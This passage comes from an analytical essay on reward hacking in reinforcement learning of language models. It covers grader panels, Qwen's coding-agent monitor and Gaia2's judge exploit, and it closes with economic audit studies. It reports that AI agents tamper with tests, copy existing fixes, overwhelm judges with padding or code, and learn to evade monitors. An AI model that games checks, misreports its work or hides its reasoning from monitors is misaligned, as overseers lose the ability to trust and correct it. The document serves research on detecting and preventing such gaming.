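Their bound on search is more encouraging. Suppose an agent writes K answers and the panel picks the one it scores highest. If very large errors are rare, the panel overrates the winner on average by at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant bias, where v measures the spread of the judges' averaged error. The bound rises by only 41% between 100 answers and 10,000. If each judge's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as correlated as Kohli's, the bound for 10,000 answers is about 4.3 with one judge and 2.9 with nine. With nine independent judges, it would be 1.4. The bound may not hold for a model in training,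 which can move toward answers where the judges' errors are larger.

In a test on school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, choosing answers by the average score of five judges found a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge. The average also overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less. Other ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, were not clearly better than averaging. The model that wrote the answers was weak and only 3% of them were correct, so any panel had few correct answers to find.

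### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains against a single grader. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both graders against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that had no part in the training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of the criteria in each field.

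The researchers checked the model's answers every 25 training steps. At each checkpoint, they identified the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
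| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. The two scores stayed close together with the strong grader. Exploitation grew in the same way in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, under the weak medical grader.

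Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, suggest that the model with the weak grader eventually got worse. Its score peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model with the strong grader was still improving at the end. A rising exploitation rate alone would not show a decline, because the rate can also rise when real improvement slows and the grader keeps making the same number of mistakes. Those mistakes then make up a larger share of the new credits.

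The weak grader made about seven times as many false accepts, but both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required claim, or were on the right topic but missed the specific point. This makes it hard to assume that their errors are independent, though it doesn't prove that both graders would wrongly accept the same answers.

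Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrowed during training as the panel's score rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. Under the weak graders, it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record can't reveal false accepts, so this sign can't be guaranteed to work, though the correlation could still hold in practice.

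### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has. After the medical run with the strong grader, the three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubrics explain much of this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to faults it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

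The same three models gave opposite verdicts when the question changed, so the question mattered more than the choice of models. Adding a different kind of check would probably help a panel more than adding another model with the same rubric. One judge could grade without the rubric, another could look up the facts, and a third could use the product it grades, as the Qwen Team's judge does with web pages.

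### Is the panel only a better proxy?

The reference panel is a proxy too, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat it as ground truth. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts, about the same as human experts' agreement with each other.

Errors in the panel can distort the exploitation rate in either direction. A new credit counts as exploitation only if all three members reject it, so an answer that fools one of them goes uncounted. But some answers that all three reject may be right, and so would be wrongly counted. Afrin and Shihab show that any noisy reference has a related problem, because its random errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share.

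A model that learns to fool the judge it trains against can also fool the stronger judge used as the standard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which models trained against judges that reason before they grade. The models learned to write answers that also fooled the researchers' stronger judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

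The panel is still useful for comparing the two graders, because it judged both sets of runs and found a large difference between them. It may share more errors with the strong grader than with the weak one, which would make the strong grader look too good, but the HealthBench results also favor the strong grader. The panel is much less useful for estimating how much gaming remains with the strong grader, because that estimate depends on how much gaming the panel misses.

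### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact standard

Arunkumar and colleagues could compute the true score of every explanation in their task, which was to explain access decisions, so they didn't need a panel. They trained a model against verifiers with seven kinds of flaw. The model's true score started at 0.731, and training with an exact verifier raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

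| What the flawed verifier does | Its scores are on average | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the decision | Too high | 0.714 |
| Accepts any features that settle the decision, however many extra ones | Too high | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Penalizes missing features but not extra ones | Too high | 0.692 |
| Confuses related features | Slightly too high | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Misreads whether each feature was cited, 15% of the time | Too low | 0.678 and 0.648 |
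| Uses rules with one rule missing | Too low | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | Slightly too low | 0.865 |

A wrong score did little harm if the verifier still ranked explanations correctly. The verifier with a missing rule scored the final explanations more than 0.3 too low, but the model still learned about as well as it did with the exact verifier.

The researchers tested each verifier on explanations with known faults and counted how often it preferred the worse of two. They multiplied this ranking error by the share of training steps in which the rewards differed enough to teach the model anything. When this product was the same, verifiers that gave scores that were too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave scores that were too low.

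This is probably because accepting bad work rewards a particular habit, such as padding an explanation with extra features, and so makes it more common. Rejecting good work wastes training but doesn't push the model toward any particular habit. This comparison is of damage per unit of ranking error, though. In total, random misreading at 15% did about as much harm as the verifier that the model gamed by padding.

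The evidence for the exact ratio is thin because it comes from only 13 runs with a small model. When the researchers repeated the work with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5, and the padding did much less damage than before. The difference was in the same direction, but its size remains unknown.

If false accepts are the more dangerous error, a panel should lean toward strictness, for instance by accepting an answer only if every judge does. This trades some false accepts for false rejections, which is worthwhile as long as enough good answers still earn a reward. But a panel may not always be necessary. In the test on explanations with known faults, the language model judge preferred the worse explanation in only about 9% of comparisons, and the one model trained against it did as well as the models trained with the exact verifier. The test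 on explanations, however, required someone to know the right ranking.

### Errors an agent can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether an agent can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment they review, a language model kept improving at mathematics even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. It reached 72.0%, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the verifier for an arithmetic task wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier.

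The model in those arithmetic experiments didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. This is a better argument for diverse checks than multiplying their error rates. If a trick fools only some of the judges, it gets less reward than an honest answer, and training may never reinforce it. Choosing at random which check to apply might have a similar effect, but a trick that fools all the judges still gets full reward.

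When errors are random, the difference in harm between false accepts and false rejections is smaller. On a programming task with equally informative verifiers, the score was 14.6 when errors were mostly false accepts and 16.0 when they were mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar and colleagues mention a study of school mathematics in which random false rejections did more harm. The case for strictness is therefore strongest where an agent can learn to cause false accepts.

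Moya and colleagues explain why such errors can grow quickly. False accepts contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so as that share grows, training more strongly favors producing more of them. Learning from correct responses can strengthen or counteract this effect.

There is also a proof that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer false accepts without also losing correct responses. A fixed panel is a larger verifier, so the result also applies to its combined verdict. Adding a judge can reveal some of what the old panel missed, but we can't tell from the enlarged panel's final verdicts what it still misses.

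There is little direct evidence about panels of modern judges in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have proposed ways to combine judges with correlated errors but have not tested these methods in reinforcement learning.

### One extra check in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one additional check stopped an exploit. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents do everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as finding the city where most of a user's friends live. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a correct solution. It uses exact rules for details like an email's ID and a language model for free text. On 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judge alone.

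An early version of this verifier also served as a training reward. In search tasks, the only action to check was the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judge and made it accept wrong answers. The researchers then applied the same check on message style to every task, and the exploit didn't return in later runs.

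The repair worked under favorable conditions. The researchers noticed the trick, it left an obvious mark, and an honest reply about someone's friends doesn't need to contain code, so a style check removed the trick with almost no harm to honest answers. Padding in a medical answer is harder to exclude, because completeness is one of the rubric's criteria and some of the extra material is useful. The later runs show only that the agent found no other exploit under that amount of training.

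A repair to another judge held up less well when researchers searched for new tricks. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, short strings of text could fool a judge, so the researchers retrained it on the strings they had found. Average false accepts during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had previously collapsed did so again. A new search then found other strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

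## Qwen's coding agents: a monitor revised during training

Repairing a judge once may not be enough, because a new search can find new tricks. A developer who expects this can keep repairing the check while the agent trains, as the Qwen Team did with its coding agents in *The Verification Horizon*. The case is unusual because the team accepts a version of the regress argument and reports on training through several rounds of the regress.

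The tasks came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. An automated pipeline collected changes that had fixed a reported problem, separated each fix from its tests, and restored the project to its earlier, broken state. The agent had to write its own fix and earned a reward if the tests passed.

### Better tests and fewer leaks

The pipeline accepted a set of tests only if the broken code failed them and the repaired code passed. Tests can meet this condition and still have little to do with the instructions. In one task the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required an operator it didn't mention. In another, the agent had to fix a library that wouldn't load without an optional package, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so an agent could pass them without fixing the bug.

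The team used a model to inspect the tasks and removed the ones it rated as poor. The model made mistakes, especially about whether the tests matched the instructions. Its best version scored 81 out of 100 on that check, measured by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. Training on the remaining tasks still improved results on two outside benchmarks and left a third about the same.

The team also removed known leaks. A project's stored history can include the original fix, so the team deleted changes made after its date. It also cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it.

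It then reviewed the agent's attempts for behavior that might still be a shortcut:

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
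| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Altering the tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| All attempts | | 59.99% |

Attempts that retrieved an existing solution had the highest pass rate. In one, the agent worked out which change on GitHub had fixed the bug and requested its code.

The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates in most rows as a sign that cleaning up the environment had made those shortcuts less rewarding. That may be right, but the table can't show it, because agents may alter tests mainly when they are stuck on hard tasks. The pass rate would then be low even if altering tests helped. If agents also retrieve solutions mainly when they are stuck, the 12-point advantage understates how much retrieval helps.

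Only about one pass in nineteen came from a retrieved solution, but training would tend to make retrieved solutions more common because they passed more often than other attempts.

### The monitor

The team's next repair was a monitor that examined everything the agent did on a task, including its commands, its internet requests, and the files it opened or edited. The monitor compared these actions with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix. Each entry specified the evidence to look for, the leak it might indicate, and what to do about it. A match reduced the reward.

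The team revised the monitor's list of shortcuts during training. After each interval, they sampled recent attempts, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer read these attempts for new shortcuts. The team added any that recurred to the list and used the updated monitor in the next interval.

Penalizing a shortcut whether or not it works seems sensible. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained on attempted shortcuts with monitors trained only on successful ones. When agents could edit the tests, the monitors trained only on successes were poor at recognizing attempts, and some rated them less suspicious than honest work. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to game the check, but those monitors had learned to treat its attempt as innocent.

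The Qwen Team evaluated its model on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The team counted a pass as clean if the monitor found nothing suspicious. The last column is the sum of the clean passes and the passes with a shortcut.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes with a shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
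| Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The first figure in each cell is for the model without the monitor and the second is for the model with it. Without the monitor, shortcuts made up more than 40% of all passes. Late in that training run, clean passes fell sharply even though the overall pass rate could stay high.

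The monitored model's overall test pass rate was almost 8 percentage points lower, so anyone choosing between the two models by test results alone would have picked the one that gamed more.

### What counts as clean

The monitor that shaped the training also determined which passes counted as clean. If the agent had learned shortcuts that the monitor missed, the table would list passes that relied on them as clean.

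Suppose an unmonitored agent passes 30% of tasks by gaming and the monitor detects 95% of these cases. After training, the agent still games 10% of tasks, but with tricks that the monitor detects only 5% of the time. The detected rate would then fall from 28.5% to 0.5%, almost the same as the Qwen Team's result, although a third of the gaming remained.

Some gaming may leave no trace in the record. The fixes in public benchmarks are often available online, so a model may reproduce one from its early training data instead of solving the problem. That would make the model look better at solving new problems than it is.

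The monitor could also err in the other direction, because it counts an agent that looks up the original fix and then writes its own as having used a shortcut. If training only stopped the agent from making unnecessary searches, clean passes would rise without any improvement in its programming.

The fall in total passes is modest evidence that the monitor removed some real gaming, because an agent that had replaced every old shortcut with an equally good hidden one could have kept all its passes. The fall doesn't measure how much gaming remained.

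An independent measure would need a check that had no part in training and doesn't share the monitor's blind spots. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a leaky evaluator supplies the reward and a strict one only audits the results. Jiang and colleagues used more kinds of evidence, giving each problem 12 hidden test cases and having a separate model look for tampering in the finished files. A second model agreed with the first model's labels on 95.9% of the cases it reviewed. AI-assisted human reviewers who couldn't see the labels agreed on 97.0% of a sample of 305.

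By these standards, using the HACKTRACE monitor as a penalty reduced the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%. Even this measurement isn't fully independent of the monitor, which was trained on the judge's labels and may make some of the same mistakes. Hidden tests are less affected by this problem, although some shortcuts pass them too.

A useful test of the Qwen Team's agents would turn off internet access completely and use bugs that programmers fixed after the model's training data ended. The agent could then neither look up the answer nor remember it. The team did turn off the network when it evaluated a different model on building whole projects. The team could also have people read a random sample of clean passes. If they read 300 and found no gaming, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, provided they could recognize gaming.

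### When to train on a monitor

Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its gaming instead of stopping it. This reasoning, often called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers.

One response is to show the monitor only the model's output, not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this doesn't fully protect the reasoning. A model that learns to write innocent-looking outputs may start writing innocent-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make an innocent-looking output more likely, in which case training rewards both.

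The Qwen Team's monitor relied largely on actions, which are harder to conceal than reasoning. An agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning, but if it downloads a solution, the request still appears in the log. To avoid detection, it would have to find a download that looks like ordinary work.

Models can learn to disguise outputs too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems in which it could replace the function that ran the tests. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors used its answers or its internal states. When the researchers penalized whatever a monitor flagged, most runs still ended with the model gaming the tests.

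The model learned fairly simple ways to get past the judge, which was another language model. Among answers that gamed the tests, the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it. The share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These additions made the replaced function look more legitimate.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The model could not learn which cases the random errors would affect. Although the 90% monitor was wrong 10% of the time, an honest attempt still earned a higher average reward (about 1.25) than gaming (about 0.8).

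Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed gaming more, but they also increased the model's incentive to learn what the monitor responded to. Including easier problems in training reduced gaming with or without a monitor, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often.

One of their experiments resembles the Qwen Team's revisions. The researchers collected examples of gaming from three unmonitored runs and used them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. When they repeated those runs using the probe to penalize gaming, the model did not start gaming or learn to evade the probe. In seven runs with the training problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed gaming, but the model's internal states shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Even a monitor trained on examples of an agent's own gaming may therefore lose some accuracy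 when the training run changes slightly.

Developers can also reward a model for keeping its reasoning informative. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have the model produce several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt. They base the extra reward on how much more likely an output is after its own reasoning than it is on average across all the pieces. If a model reasons as though it were solving the problem but then hard-codes the answers to the tests, its reasoning does little to predict its output, so the extra reward is small. In their experiments, adding this reward prevented concealment even when the model also trained against a monitor.

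A similar method can partly undo concealment that a model has already learned. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that gamed 86.3% of programming tasks, while a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4% of those cases. After further training without any feedback from the monitor, the model gamed 26.6% of tasks and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cases, which is a large improvement but still leaves most of the gaming undetected.

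*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, an essay, turns the choice into a formula. Before training on the monitor, let a be the probability of ending up with a well-behaved model, w the probability of one whose misbehavior the monitor detects, and s the probability of one whose misbehavior it misses. These add up to 1. Suppose that training eliminates every model the monitor can catch and multiplies the ratio of well-behaved to undetected misbehaving models by R. The probability of undetected misbehavior becomes

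s / (s + Ra).

This is no higher than before only if s + Ra is at least 1, which means R ≥ 1 + w/a.

In the essay's example, w is 0.6 and a is 0.3, so s is 0.1. If training only removes the models that the monitor catches, R is 1, the risk of undetected misbehavior rises from 10% to 25%, and the probability of a well-behaved model rises from 30% to 75%. To keep the risk at 10%, training would have to triple the ratio of good behavior to undetected misbehavior.

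The essay's emphasis on undetected cases makes sense because it is about models that deliberately hide bad intentions. For ordinary shortcuts in programming, a developer might accept the trade because detected gaming also does damage. But nobody can determine R from the monitor's own results. The essay suggests building several monitors that make different errors, training against some and keeping the others for evaluation, although the result may not hold in situations that nobody measured.

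Developers thus have a reason to train on a monitor when its errors are hard to exploit and honest work still earns a good reward. But when a monitor is their best way to find out whether training worked, as monitors of a model's reasoning often are, they have a reason to keep it out of training. The Qwen Team used its monitor both to train the model and to check whether training had worked.

### From reading a web page to using it

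The Qwen Team also trained models to build web pages. Here the substance is a page that looks right and works when somebody uses it. The team's first judge scored each page from its code and screenshots, using a checklist that averaged about 26 items.

This judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people in only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages. Training rewards individual pages, so a judge can rank models well enough and still be a poor source of rewards.

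When the team used judges of this kind in training, the model wrote longer and longer code and got higher scores for it. Code for a menu can look thorough even if the menu doesn't open, and a screenshot shows the page at only one moment.

In the team's replacement, one model plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program carries them out on the page in a real browser and records the results. A judge then scores frames from the recording. Training with this judge produced better test scores than training with the static judges, and the code stayed about the same length.

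This is a move from form toward substance, because the page has to do something before it gets credit. It also makes faking harder. Writing a page that works may be easier for a model than faking the right response to many different actions.

This setup can still be gamed. The planner chooses all its actions before it sees how the page responds, so a page could pass while working only on the most obvious paths. For example, a "save" button could display a confirmation without saving anything, and the judge would detect this only if the plan included a later check. The judge also receives the source code along with the recording, so code written to influence it might still have some effect, even though the reported runs show no growth in length.

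The team has some independent evidence that the new judge helps. A model wrote four versions of each page, and the team used the judge to select which to train on. The resulting model's score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Choosing among four versions applies light optimization pressure compared with a long reinforcement learning run, so this is better evidence that the judge recognizes good pages than that it is hard to game.

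### A few rounds or an endless regress?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve and that verifiers have to develop along with the agents they check. Its experiments support only the narrower claims that tests alone became a poor reward for fixing bugs, that judges that read code and screenshots became a poor reward for web pages, and that a better check helped in both cases.

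The experiments don't show that the monitor had to keep changing. The team compared a model trained without a monitor to one trained with a monitor that it kept updating. It didn't report a run with the original list of patterns left unchanged, so that list may account for most of the difference. The team also didn't report how many times it revised the monitor or how many patterns each revision added. If later revisions added fewer patterns, that would suggest the agent was running out of new shortcuts, at least of the kinds the reviewer could recognize.

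Jiang and colleagues' monitor stayed accurate while the agent trained against it, which shows that a fixed check can survive some optimization. But their experiment used a fairly small model, so it provides little evidence about agents that keep getting more capable. The evidence from both groups is consistent with a few successful rounds of repair, but it does not show whether the rounds would ever end.

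*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a verifier before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Developers can then fix those errors before any reward depends on them. A stronger agent might still find other errors later, but fuzzing can save several rounds of revision.

Revision can also make a check worse. The Qwen Team used an AI evaluator to grade projects written from scratch and repeatedly revised its instructions. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some fixed bugs in the code before grading it. The team measured how often the evaluator picked the best of several candidates, as judged by the original projects' tests. Over the first four revisions, this rate rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. After a fifth revision added still more rules, it fell to 59.6%. There were only about a hundred tasks, so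 part of that drop could be chance, but the extra rules didn't help.

The team used this evaluator to select training examples. They didn't update it alongside an agent in training, but they list updating it as the agent improves among their ideas for future work. The monitor's list of patterns is the only check in the paper reported to have changed during reinforcement learning.

Each revision also needs information that the old check didn't have. For the monitor, that information came from an AI reviewer that read what the agent had done, and so had more to work with than pass or fail verdicts. But its reviews showed new ways to break a rule, not what users wanted. That was enough for copied solutions, because people had already decided that copying the answer wasn't legitimate debugging. It would be less useful where nobody had said what counts as good work.

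To learn about intent, the team collected more than 125,000 conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. After the opening request, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Some complaints contained information that a test might have missed, such as one engineer's point that the logic had to change as well as the names.

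The team then trained a model to favor work that users had approved and avoid work they had rejected. It scored 28.1% on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on the same kind of conversations without the approval and rejection labels.

Users can report only the problems they notice. An engineer who sees that a program runs may ask for the next feature without realizing that the assistant weakened a test, so the labels would contain no complaint. Reading the code might reveal the problem, but nobody has time to read everything an agent writes.

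## Random audits, and who checks the auditor

Someone who can't read everything an agent writes can still examine a small random sample closely and set a heavy penalty for any gaming in it. By the cost inequality, this is enough to make honest work pay if

h − g ≤ q(R + F),

where h − g is what gaming saves, q the chance of getting caught, R the reward and F the penalty.

Suppose a job pays 100, costs 50 to do honestly and costs 5 to fake, so faking saves 45. If the only penalty is losing the reward, the audit probability q must be at least 45/100, or 45%, to remove the gain from faking. With an added penalty of 800, q only has to be 45/(100 + 800), or 5%.

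The audit rate may have to be much higher than q, because an audit doesn't always expose the gaming. If a is the share of jobs the auditor examines and d is the chance that an examination exposes a gamed job, then q = a × d. With the penalty of 800, an auditor who recognizes half of the gamed jobs they examine has to examine 10% of all jobs, and one who recognizes only 5% has to examine every job. If the auditor can't recognize a trick at all, d and q are both zero, however many jobs the auditor examines and however large the penalty is.

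An agent can also choose a trick that the auditor is less likely to expose. Suppose a crude trick costs 5 and an examination exposes it 90% of the time, while a subtle one costs 20 and an examination exposes it 10% of the time. If the auditor examines a tenth of all jobs, the crude trick saves 45 but loses 81 on average. The subtle trick saves 30 and loses only 9 on average, so the agent uses the subtle one. The auditor would have to examine a third of all jobs to deter it.

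Heavy penalties also make the auditor's mistakes more expensive. In this example, an honest worker earns 50 after costs. If the auditor examines every job and wrongly condemns more than about 5.6% of the honest ones, honest workers lose money on average.

### Village roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of a higher audit rate in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. In nearly half of the villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

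To measure theft separately from the audits, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Others surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with the village's reported spending. Four short test roads, built under supervision, showed how much material disappears without any theft.

Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with one. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about 8. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. This suggests that the threat of an audit reduced the missing spending, since a visit after construction comes too late to prevent theft.

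Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found some problem in 90% of the villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or an irregular tender, which doesn't prove theft. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* adds that people often considered the audit agency corrupt. The auditors can't have been entirely corrupt, because their ratings partly agreed with those of Olken's engineers.

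The penalty was also weak. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and a village head mostly risked embarrassment and losing the next election. The audits worked best where the head faced an election within two years. Estimates suggest that audits in those villages would reduce missing spending to about 6%.

Officials seem to have found another way to benefit. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 30% of households had such work. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction, but not who got the jobs.

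Olken considers this suggestive evidence that favoritism partly replaced theft. Another possible explanation is that officials who expected an audit hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. But people with many social ties, whom officials could presumably also trust, didn't gain in the same way, and relatives more often got the better-paid skilled jobs. Even if favoritism explains the whole increase, the village was probably better off, because the relatives who were hired at least helped build the road.

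A second check added little. Olken had hundreds of invitations distributed for the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in another paper called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that villagers' monitoring reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. Two checks can therefore achieve less together than their separate effects added up, even if they miss different things, because the people who carry out one may leave the work to the other.

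### When vagueness helps

Officials in the audited villages had received a letter specifying what the audit would cover. A vaguer letter might have made them more careful about hiring relatives, at least until they learned that auditors didn't ask about it.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this sort of vagueness is worthwhile. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted candidates for the civil service not to know which parts of a subject an exam would cover. In their model, an agent works on two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer doesn't know, and wants a reasonable amount of both. If pay is a known weighted sum of the two results, the agent concentrates on the easier task. Offering a choice of such pay rules doesn't solve the problem. The employer can instead announce two rules, each favoring a different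 task, and toss a coin to choose between them after the work is finished.

A student with ten hours to prepare for an exam on one of two equally likely topics faces a similar choice. Suppose each hour on a topic is worth one mark if that topic comes up. A student who spends all ten hours on one topic gets either 10 marks or none, while one who spends five on each gets 5 for certain. The average is 5 in both cases. A student who dislikes risk will split the time, but one who cares only about the average will study whichever topic is easier.

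The coin toss has a cost, because people who dislike risk want higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some known rule is better in any of these cases:

- The agent has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The agent doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer doesn't need the two tasks to be in balance.

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a model trained this way is like the student who doesn't mind risk, and drawing the weights at random would not by itself make it divide its effort. A developer who can measure both tasks could instead reward the lower of the two scores.

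### Auditors whom the polluters paid

All of this assumes that the auditor is honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking all the measurements properly at a typical textile factory cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

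Their reports looked suspicious too. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% over the limit in the auditors' reports.

The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, and the rest earned as little as 35,000.

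False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop wasn't just due to better auditors joining the program. Truthful reports were only a means to the substance the regulator wanted, which was less pollution. The factories' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the improvement.

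False reporting didn't stop. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes together. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Repeat readings alone, for instance, would leave a factory free to hire an auditor known for leniency.

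### Ann's till

The engineers in Gujarat could also have taken bribes, and so could anyone sent to check on them. The economist David Rahman addresses this regress in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010; final version 2012). He starts with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look.

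Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

Suppose Ann takes money on 10% of nights, and checking the till costs Bob effort worth $9. She pays $99 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $11 for correctly reporting none. If Bob checks, he can expect

0.9 × $11 + 0.1 × $99 − $9 = $10.80

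a night. If he always reports a mismatch without checking, or always reports none, he can expect $9.90, so checking pays better. Employers already use versions of this. Airport security managers project images of bombs onto the screens of baggage inspectors, and buyers of online piecework mix in pictures whose quality they already know.

Ann doesn't need a second monitor to watch Bob, because she knows what she took. Rahman's general argument covers every way a monitor might depart from instructions. If a departure would change the pattern of the monitor's reports in some situation, the employer can occasionally create that situation and make pay depend on the report. If it would never change the pattern, the monitor still provides the same information, so nobody needs to prevent the departure. The monitor might then depart from that behavior too, but the sequence has to end because the number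 of options is finite.

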